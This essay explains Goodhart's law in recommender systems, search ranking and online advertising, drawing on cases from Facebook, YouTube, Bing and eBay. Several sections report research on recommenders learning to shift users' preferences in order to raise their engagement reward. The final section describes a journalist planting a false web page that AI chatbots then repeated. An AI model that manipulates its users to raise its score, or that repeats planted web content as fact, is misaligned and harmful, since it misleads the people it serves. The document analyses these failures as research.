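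Whether real platforms have heavy-tailed errors probably depends on the metric. An A/B test averages over many users, which usually brings the noise close to a bell curve, and a firm can limit the influence of unusual users by capping their totals, as Kohavi and colleagues did with additions to shopping carts. A ranking model's error on a single item is not averaged in this way. Fan and colleagues found only a few percent of over-prediction, but they averaged over the top 2% or 10% of records, which could hide a few enormous errors at the very top. The evidence for the mild effect is good, while the strong effect remains a mathematical possibility. A platform could check for it by auditing its very highest scores, and a developer worried about noise in a reward model could do the same.

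## What goes wrong when a metric is pushed beyond its usual range?

In the strong case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, rare, very large errors cause the harm. Extremal Goodhart can occur without any random error, even on a platform that measures its proxy perfectly.

### Two ways for the link to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change of regime.

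In model insufficiency, the same relationship between the proxy and the goal holds everywhere, but whoever chose the proxy fitted too simple a formula to it. The formula is nearly right in the range where the data came from, and selection then moves outside that range. Suppose the value a viewer gets from t minutes of video in an evening is t − t²/200. Analysts who have only seen people watch for up to 20 minutes will find something close to a straight line, because the squared term is small in that range (10 minutes are worth 9.5 and 20 minutes are worth 18). If they conclude that more minutes always mean more value, they will be wrong beyond 100 minutes. Value peaks at 50 at that point and falls to zero by 200 minutes.

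In a change of regime, the relationship between two quantities changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A faulty instrument can have the same effect. If a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, the damage at readings near its limit will be greater than the usual trend predicts.

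Careful statistical analysis of ordinary data might reveal the squared term in the video example, but it can't reveal a change that begins only at scores higher than those in the data.

### A boundary at radius 5

Garrabrant's circle of points shows how an extremal failure can occur even when the proxy and the goal are strongly correlated. Suppose both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that no point can lie more than 5 from the centre, so proxy² + goal² is at most 25. The highest possible goal value for a proxy score M is then √(25 − M²).

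| Proxy score | Average goal if there were no boundary | Highest possible goal | Average goal with the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a proxy score of 4, the trend already predicts a higher goal value than is possible. At a score of 4.8, the average goal value is about 3.5 below the proxy score. Only about 1.0 of that shortfall would exist without the boundary, so only that part is regressional. The boundary causes the other 2.6 or so.

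The boundary excludes only about one point in 5,000, so the overall correlation barely changes. But among 10,000 or so random points, the one with the highest proxy score has an average goal value of about 2.7, and no other number of draws does much better. With a billion draws, the highest-scoring point has a proxy score of about 4.6 but a goal value of only about 1.8, roughly the same as with 50 draws.

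### Features left out of the proxy

A boundary like this could come from limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that maximizes a proxy containing only some of them. Beyond some point, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

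Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. The total is 16, and the proxy, which is revenue plus quality, is 2. If the system raises revenue and quality to 5 and lets the other two fall to 5, the proxy rises to 10 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. If it keeps going, revenue and quality end at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0. The proxy has then risen to about 14.1, but the total has fallen to the same figure, which is lower than where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

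They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little more and use the freed attention to earn more revenue, so the optimization wouldn't have finished. Diversity falls even if the objective doesn't penalize it, because the resources it takes up can be used to raise revenue.

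This doesn't prove that the final state is bad, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually does arbitrarily large harm. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Roughly, this is true when each further gain in an attribute matters less or takes more to achieve than the one before. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

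Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot changes the world, while someone choosing points from Garrabrant's circle only selects among existing points. Both failures are extremal because the early steps help and the later ones do harm.

### When the final state beats the starting point

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the theorem is weaker than it looks, because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. In his example, the true value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20.

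An optimizer that maximizes happiness will end with no beauty and with happiness at about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world started with happiness and beauty both at 3, where the true value was 6, but a small gain if both started at 2, where it was 4. The optimizer, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases.

Stopping early would have been better even in the second world. At (2, 2) some resources are unused, so happiness can rise to 4 without any loss of beauty, which brings the true value to 6. Gaining the last quarter-point of happiness then removes both points of beauty, and the true value falls to 4.25. The small overall gain that Neth describes can therefore include a large loss from the peak, if the optimizer uses up the unused resources first.

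Neth also thinks the theorem's conditions are too strict. They exclude any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, although a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes Actual Balance instead. This condition requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. It holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

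Neth's condition is easier to apply to a platform because it requires a comparison with the present instead of a claim about unlimited harm. For example, if a feed with no accurate news but as much engagement as possible would be worse than today's feed, and the proxy omits accuracy, then enough optimization will make the feed worse than it is now. Neth stresses that this is a long-run result. How soon the decline begins depends on the route the optimizer takes.

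### Posts near the prohibited line

An analyst looking for an extremal failure in a real feed would have to measure the goal, such as satisfaction, at several levels of the proxy, such as engagement. If satisfaction rises with engagement among ordinary posts and then levels off or falls among the most engaging ones, the failure is extremal. If the two are barely related even among ordinary posts, engagement was a poor proxy throughout, and optimizing it less aggressively won't help much.

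In a note of November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described something like the extremal pattern (the text appears in emails from the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He wrote that people engage more, on average, with posts that come closer to what Facebook prohibits, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook's research had found this in almost every category of content, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that fell just outside the definition of hate speech. Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) describes him making the same claim to reporters on the day of the note.

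Much of the pressure came from the ranking model, which favoured borderline posts because it ranked by predicted engagement, but Facebook had chosen what the model should predict. Facebook's remedy was to train other models to recognize these posts and to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules. Zuckerberg also expected this to discourage people from making such posts.

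His account is good evidence that people don't like some very engaging posts. It is weaker evidence that the relationship between engagement and liking changes at the extremes, because he gave no figures and didn't describe how well engagement tracks liking among ordinary posts. He also wrote that the pattern seems to exist wherever Facebook draws the line, which is evidence against a sudden change at any fixed level of offensiveness. It would fit a steady tendency for more provocative posts to get more engagement. If so, engagement may be a poor proxy for liking over a wide range of posts.

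Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that moving the line between allowed and prohibited content would not solve the problem. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, moved the line in January 2025 by removing some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. If the 2018 account is right, posts close to the new line should now get extra engagement.

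In 2021, YouTube disputed that borderline content is more engaging on average, pointing out that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. But a category average doesn't show how the most popular videos perform, and a few sensational ones may do extremely well while most go unwatched. View counts also depend on what YouTube recommends, and it had been demoting borderline videos since 2019. The two companies also define borderline content somewhat differently, with YouTube giving much more weight to misinformation.

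When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The ranking model had apparently been recommending videos that were bad for watch time as well as for the goal it stood in for. A model better at maximizing watch time might have avoided them, whereas better optimization makes an extremal failure worse.

Facebook also surveyed users about whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. According to the news report *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if many people had seen it. Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. In early tests, this reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often.

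This is closer to a test of the extremes, because it compares the most widely seen posts with the rest. The ranking model and users' own sharing both affect how many people see a post, while the firm sets the weight given to visits. The comparison still doesn't show where the relationship turns negative, or whether it was ever positive. The survey also measured a different goal, since people can enjoy a post they consider bad for the world.

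### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's 2012 change of metric is better documented, and the roles are clearer: the company chose the target and the model optimized for it. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Users had been complaining that sensational or off-putting videos filled their home feeds, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*.

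YouTube's new system took effect on 15 March 2012. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that views plunged but as many people visited the site as before. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Some of that increase may have other causes, because the comparison covers a whole year and the new system was only two months old.

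Many clicks on YouTube led to little watching, which is strong evidence that clicks were a poor proxy for satisfaction but only suggestive evidence of an extremal failure. A viewer clicks before seeing the video, so a click can mislead at any click rate, and creators of clickbait made clicks more misleading. YouTube still calls a click a strong indication that the viewer will find the video satisfying, and uses clicks as one signal among several. Clicks may well be informative among ordinary videos and misleading among those that attract the most clicks. Totals for the whole site can't confirm this, because they don't show how satisfaction varied with the click rate.

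Watch time also had problems. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Fortune reports that YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to replace the proxy repeatedly. At each step, the designers include in the proxy the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they require. Every step is an improvement as long as those attributes matter strictly more than the ones left out, the system wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for people to react. Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute outside the proxy, but that is difficult without a full list of those attributes.

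Neth replies that designers would need to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy, which only requires people to notice the direction of change. This rule doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement on the starting point, since things may get worse immediately.

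YouTube's history resembles Neth's rule more than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because the company changed its system after it noticed a problem. It also found that a system that maximized survey ratings could neglect accuracy, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. To account for accuracy, YouTube has human evaluators rate videos, trains a model to imitate their ratings, and demotes any video that the model classifies as borderline, even if viewers like it. After these demotions began in 2019, watch time on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70% in the United States. That figure depends on how well YouTube can identify borderline videos, because a misleading video that its model misses would be neither demoted nor counted.

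## What goes wrong when the metric moves without the goal?

In causal Goodhart, an action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, so the failure can occur while every score stays in its ordinary range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Even if the model is exactly right, a large group of windmills can slow the wind enough to make the model's predictions wrong.

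### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams, which differ in the variable that the principal changes.

In the first case, the principal changes a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Suppose faster loading makes people happier with a site and leads them to view more pages. If speed accounts for half the variation in each, and nothing else connects them, happiness and page views have a correlation of 0.5. The firm then makes every page load as fast as possible. The change succeeds, since happiness and page views both rise, but their correlation falls to zero because speed no longer varies. This becomes a problem if the firm keeps using page views to choose its next changes.

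In the second diagram, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediary, and the principal changes the intermediary. For example, satisfied people open an app more often, and the firm counts visits. If the firm sends notifications that make people open the app whether or not they are satisfied, visits rise but satisfaction may not. If notifications alone determined who opens the app, the number of visits would give no information about satisfaction.

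In the third, the principal changes the proxy directly, like the teacher who changes pupils' grades. A firm can do this by accident. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, describes a test in which engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet they seemed to click more. Websites fail to record some clicks because the browser leaves the page before the record is sent, and a longer delay reduces the loss. So the new code probably raised the number of recorded clicks without making anyone click more.

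### The Bing bug

Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for its search engine, Bing: query share (Bing's share of all search engine queries) and revenue per search. Many project teams had incentives to raise these numbers.

A bug in a Microsoft experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user rose by over 30%, so Microsoft would have launched the bug if it had judged the experiment by these two metrics alone.

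People searched more because they had to try again when they didn't find what they wanted. They clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant compared with the unpaid results. Since both increases were real, repeating the test with more users wouldn't have exposed the mistake, although it can expose an A/B winner that was merely lucky.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into three factors:

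queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. With invented numbers, the bug might work like this:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results, first month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
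| Poor results, after some users turn to a competitor | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

A short experiment would show only the first two rows.

The number of users isn't useful for judging an experiment, because the design determines how many users are in each group. Queries per session should usually fall when a search engine improves, since people need fewer attempts to find an answer, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise with improvement, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to decide which changes to launch. Kohavi and colleagues also recommend against judging a change by revenue per user without a constraint, such as requiring that sessions per user not fall.

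The bug is strong evidence that worse results can raise both queries and revenue in the short term, but the long-term loss is an inference. Kohavi and colleagues compare the bug to a shop that raises its prices, which earns more at first and then loses customers to competitors. Sessions per user is still a proxy, because it also counts a new session when someone gives up and tries again an hour later, or comes back because of a reminder.

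In terms of the diagrams, the quality of the results is a shared cause of user satisfaction and the number of queries, but it moves them in opposite directions, at least at first. Data from ordinary use could hide this. People who like Bing probably use it for more of their searches, so satisfaction and queries could be positively correlated across users even though making the results worse raises queries.

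The bug was more of a warning than a Goodhart failure, because nobody was optimizing when it appeared. The firm would have become the optimizer if it had launched the change. A subtler change, such as slightly worse results beside slightly more prominent ads, could have passed the same test without anyone noticing a problem.

### Paying for customers who were already coming

Advertisers can make a similar mistake even if every click comes from a real customer. Someone who already intends to buy from a shop is more likely to click on its ad, so the ad seems to have caused a sale that would have happened anyway.

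Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this at eBay, which managed bids on over 100 million keywords and keyword combinations. Ads on searches that included the word "eBay" were the most obvious candidates for waste, because the unpaid results already linked to the site. In March 2012, eBay stopped buying these ads on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines but kept buying them on Google.

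Clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6% after eBay stopped the ads there. But shopping is seasonal, so Blake and colleagues used clicks from Google to estimate what would have happened without the change. By that estimate, eBay kept 99.5% of its clicks, because people who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link instead. In a later test in Germany, eBay stopped the ads in 8 of the 16 states and found no measurable effect on revenue, although the small number of states made that estimate noisy.

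Ads on other searches, such as "used gibson les paul", had a better chance of working, since the person searching might not know that eBay sells guitars. Google can show ads by region, so eBay tested these ads by stopping them in 68 of the 210 US media markets for 60 days and comparing the change in sales there with the change in the other 142. It chose the test markets partly at random and partly to match the past sales trends of a control group.

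Attributed sales, meaning purchases that people made within 24 hours of clicking one of eBay's Google ads, fell by over 72% in the test markets, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads had been adding only 0.66% to sales, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They then used public figures to estimate the return on the ads. eBay's annual US revenue was about $2.88 billion, and it spent $51 million on search ads. The ads would have had to add about 1.8% to revenue to pay for themselves. An increase of 0.66% brings in about $19 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent.

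| Method | Estimated return on ad spending |
|---|---|
| Compare revenue with ad spending, without an experiment | 4,173% |
| The same, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

The first estimate is so high because an advertiser that pays per click automatically spends more when more people want to buy. In eBay's data, 10% more spending came with 9% more revenue, which a naive analyst would mistake for the effect of the ads. Adjusting for region and date removes some of the error, but not the part due to differences in what people intend to buy.

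The experimental estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. It covers only the short term, so it could miss the value of new customers who return for years. The ads did bring in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not measurably affect. Blake and colleagues expect similar results for other famous brands but not for a new shop that few people know.

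This case resembles the third diagram, because an ad can raise attributed sales just by changing how a customer reaches the site. Buying a bigger ad for the word "eBay" would improve the proxy but do almost nothing for the goal.

The advertiser is both the optimizer and the principal, and it pays for its own mistake. The ad seller gains from the mistake without having to fake anything. In 2013, Google advised advertisers to calculate their return by taking the revenue from sales made through the ads, subtracting the cost of the ads and dividing by that cost. This method credits the ads with every purchase that follows a click. Blake and colleagues point out that ad sellers, publishers and even the consultants who measure returns benefit when advertisers increase their budgets.

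Google's researchers had run experiments too, and reported that 89% of paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. In eBay's test of non-brand ads, most of the lost paid clicks did not return by other routes either. But someone may visit eBay several times before buying one guitar, so extra clicks don't necessarily mean extra sales, and an experiment that measures only clicks can't establish whether the ads increased sales.

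### Would a recommender change its users?

In the Bing and eBay cases, people chose which numbers to pursue and which changes to make. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that recommenders can produce a causal failure by themselves. The New Statesman quotes his claim that designers expected social media algorithms to show people more of what they already liked, but the algorithms learned to raise their reward "by making the user more predictable". He thinks users with extreme preferences are easier to predict, so an algorithm can raise its reward by making people more extreme.

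Suppose a recommender shows someone 100 posts a day. A varied feed gets 10 clicks a day. A feed about one political cause gets 8 a day for the first 30 days and 15 a day after that, because the person has become more interested in the cause. The varied feed leads by 300 clicks to 240 after 30 days but trails by 600 to 690 after 60. A model that maximizes the next click would choose the varied feed at the start, but one that maximizes clicks over two months would choose the political feed.

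This is an intervention on a shared cause, since a person's interests affect both what they click on and what they value. It is unclear whether the goal has risen or fallen. The person may be glad to have found the new interest, even though they would not have asked for that feed on the first day.

### Simulations with the incentive built in

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a system will learn to act on. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, whether by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. But if it is trained only on the next click, it may never learn to change its users in these ways.

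Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point in the next round. Training counted only the current round's points, so the program should have learned not to cooperate, and with a standard learning method that almost always happened. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. One reason is that copies that had cooperated earlier were already receiving the extra point when the training procedure compared scores.

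In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service less if its top article doesn't interest them. Users therefore changed under any recommender. Replacing weak copies of the recommender with strong ones made the predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The service usually ended up with a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. The researchers also moved the copies between separate groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This had mostly fixed the problem in the simple game but did not work well here.

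A platform might test several ranking models for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Even if each model predicts only the next click, the platform would then be optimizing engagement over the long term, because it compares the models after they have had time to affect their users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared short-term and long-term recommenders. Its simulated users start with similar tastes and gradually adopt tastes that the feed makes easy to satisfy. Users with some tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

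The team then asked how much users would have valued the same items if their tastes had not changed, or had changed only as they do under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

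The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its items had about zero value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-term recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the other two measures to the training objective greatly reduced the change in tastes and lowered engagement somewhat.

These simulations show that the mechanism is coherent and that the training method matters, but not how strong the mechanism is on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Russell's public claim that such manipulation has already happened is therefore stronger than the evidence in a paper he helped to write. The concern is still relevant to real systems, because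 YouTube and Meta have published work on recommenders trained for long-term results.

### Evidence from real users

Several experiments suggest that recommendations can change what people do or think. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that more personalized recommendations on Spotify increased engagement and narrowed the range of what each person listened to. They also affected what people looked for on their own, which is harder to explain if the system was only matching existing habits.

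*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes a seven-week experiment on X that randomly assigned active users to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One reason may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. Neither switch changed people's partisanship or hostility towards the other side, so the result doesn't fit the idea that the algorithm makes people more extreme in general.

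Other results on polarization are mixed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not make their attitudes less polarized. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down the feed, and hostility towards the other party rose or fell accordingly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems and also found a significant effect on polarization. But people designed four of those systems to reduce polarization, so the result shows that a ranking can influence attitudes, but not that an engagement-maximizing model has learned to do so. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in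 *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, add that researchers define these effects differently, which makes their findings hard to compare.

A lasting change in behaviour may also come from the recommender rather than from a change in users' tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The campaign changed people's behaviour, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and people's feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. From the engagement data alone, someone might have concluded that the campaign had changed what people wanted. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues more generally that it is difficult to tell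 whether a recommender has learned about its users or changed them.

There is reasonable evidence that recommenders influence people, but little evidence that they do so because predictable people raise their scores. The X result, for example, would look the same if the algorithm had been optimizing only for immediate clicks and the change in opinions was a side effect. That would still be concerning, but the model would not have learned to change its users as a way to raise its score.

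A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning people to a short-term or a long-term recommender for several months. It would then show everyone randomly chosen posts and train a new model to predict each group's clicks. If the long-term group's clicks were easier to predict, the long-term recommender would have changed the people themselves, because neither group's feed would now depend on the old model's data about them. Showing random posts would reduce engagement somewhat, but at least one large platform has accepted a similar loss. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which the platform randomly drew the preference weights for treated users' feeds each day.

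## What changes when outside actors game the metric?

A metric can still fail because other people learn what it rewards, even if the firm corrects its forecasts for noise, stays within the range it has tested and runs careful experiments. These people look for the easiest way to get a high score, and they look again each time the firm closes a loophole.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of gaming by outside actors, depending on whether the principal rewards high scores. In the form they name after Campbell's law, the outsider has its own goal and exploits a metric that the principal uses for something else. In the cobra effect, the principal rewards people for raising the metric, which gives them a new goal.

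### Borrowing someone else's selection

The vitamin seller who put sales pitches in the videos with the most alarming titles is an example of the first form. In that case, X, the unrelated feature that the principal's proxy rewards, was how alarming a title was.

Suppose a search engine gives a site one point if its pages are useful and another if its web address has a good reputation (X). There are 800 sites, 200 for each combination of useful or useless and reputable or not, and the engine shows only the 200 that get both points. A casino operator can put its pages on 400 sites. If it picks them at random, about 100 of the 200 sites shown will carry casino pages, but if it picks the 400 reputable ones, all 200 will. Because the engine favors reputable addresses, targeting them doubles the casino pages' presence in the results without increasing their total number.

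In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the outsider's metric is its goal multiplied by X, and the metric and goal are uncorrelated until the principal selects. This is true only if X averages zero, because the covariance between the metric and the goal equals the average of X multiplied by the goal's variance.

The principal can also lose accuracy. Suppose its goal, the outsider's goal and X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the outsider keeps only the states in which its own goal times X is above 1, about one state in ten is left. In those states X tends to be far from zero, so its variance rises from 1 to about 2.3. The outsider has made an ordinary regressional problem worse without changing any score, because the share of a high score's lead that the principal should believe, w, falls from 0.5 to about 0.3.

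### Paying for the score

The cobra effect is named after a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more of them. In the model, the agent adds the principal's metric to its old goal. It then looks for a cause of the metric that the principal ignored, often because that cause had never varied before. The ignored cause in the story is cobra breeding, which nobody did before the reward.

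Breeding cobras is an intervention, so this is a causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal version, in which the agent only selects. An example would be a hunter who brought in cobras from remote forests, where they threatened nobody.

The two forms call for different remedies. Officials can stop a cobra problem by withdrawing the reward. The search engine pays the casino operator nothing, so it has to stop selecting on X or make X harder to borrow. Video sites often face both forms, because some creators want a share of the advertising money and others want an audience for something they sell elsewhere.

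### Search: links, reputations and mass-produced pages

Google defines search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Its list of examples includes outside actors using each of the three mechanisms:

- **Causal break:** A site owner buys links. The number of links rises, but nobody has vouched for the page.
- **Extreme range:** A page repeats the words of a likely query far more often than ordinary writing would, or hides them as white text on a white background.
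- **Noise:** Someone publishes thousands of near-worthless pages. The engine will overrate a few of them by chance, and each page costs almost nothing to make.

In March 2024 Google added three policies, explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The policy on scaled content replaced an older one on automatically generated text. It covers mass production by people as well as machines, because Google could no longer always tell which had produced a page. The other two policies concern borrowed reputation. In expired domain abuse, someone buys an abandoned web address and uses its past standing to rank new material. Google's example is a former medical site that now hosts casino content. In site reputation abuse, a site that is still running publishes a third party's pages with little oversight.

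Both are close to the Campbell model. Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site, which is reasonable when the same people wrote all of it. For a casino page on a medical site, that presumption is the X in the formula. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving such content to another established site may just move the problem, but moving the same content to a new address with no reputation to borrow is far less likely to break the rules.

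Google now treats site reputation abuse differently by region. Outside the European Economic Area, it may penalize pages that exploit the host site's reputation. Inside the area, it may rank those pages separately from the host site, which removes the host's reputation from their score. Casino pages, for example, would then compete with other casino pages on their own merits.

Most of these rules depend on purpose, which Google can't observe directly, just as it can't observe usefulness directly. So its reviewers look at indirect signs, such as whether a section's design matches the rest of the site, whether an author takes responsibility and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Spammers can imitate many of these signs too.

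### Measuring spam in product reviews

Outsiders game search rankings because visitors bring in money. A site with an affiliate link earns a commission when a visitor follows the link and buys the product, so a high ranking can be lucrative. Fortune (2024) puts the search engine optimization business, which includes plenty of legitimate work, at $76 billion in 2023.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on product reviews. Between August 2022 and September 2023, the researchers repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They took Google's results from Startpage, a search site that passes queries on to Google. For comparison they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that few site owners, if any, have a reason to optimize for. ChatNoir ranks pages mainly by matching words.

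| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Results that look like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |

In the web archive that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Pages near the top of the commercial search results had more affiliate links on average than pages further down, and their text was more repetitive. These are averages over all the pages at each rank, so they don't predict how a particular page will rank.

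The comparison with ChatNoir overstates Google's problem. The queries asked for reviews, Google found more of them, and reviews often carry affiliate links. If ChatNoir had found as many reviews as Google did, with its ratio of affiliate pages to reviews unchanged, its share of affiliate pages would have been about 25%, not far below Google's 29%. If it had found as many as Bing, its share would have been about 27%, compared with Bing's 42%, so most of Bing's excess remains. Affiliate links also don't prove that a page is spam, and Google permits them. The last column is more direct evidence because Bevendorff and colleagues judged those sites by hand, but the percentages represent only four sites for Google (9%) and one for ChatNoir (3%).

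The changes over time are better evidence that someone was working against the ranking. Spam sites often vanished from the results after Google updated its ranking, and affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. An ordinary error in a ranking formula would not gradually return after the firm corrected it. Google's results improved somewhat over the year, and Bing greatly reduced how many pages had extreme numbers of affiliate links, but the results' vocabulary became more repetitive in all the engines. The study ended before the 2024 policies, so it can't show whether they worked.

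Bevendorff and colleagues did not measure what search engines earn by tolerating spam. The Bing bug suggests that worse results can raise ad revenue for a while, at the risk of losing users later. Tolerating spam also avoids penalizing honest sites by mistake. Many newspapers publish coupons or advertising features that their readers find useful, and some of these look much like spam.

### Steering answers that an AI system writes

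Search engines and chatbots now write answers based partly on web pages, so an outsider can try to influence the answer instead of the ranking. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He made up a South Dakota championship and some of his rivals. According to Newser (2026), the page took 20 minutes to write, and within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

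This is a causal break. The systems used what web pages said as a proxy for what was true, and Germain changed a web page without changing the facts about his hot-dog eating. He had no competitors. As Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, almost nobody searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. The test is good evidence that one false page can supply an answer when no other page contradicts it. It is much weaker evidence about questions on which thousands of sites compete, such as which mortgage to choose. Germain did not claim to have discovered the trick, and he wrote in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that a growing number of people were using it.

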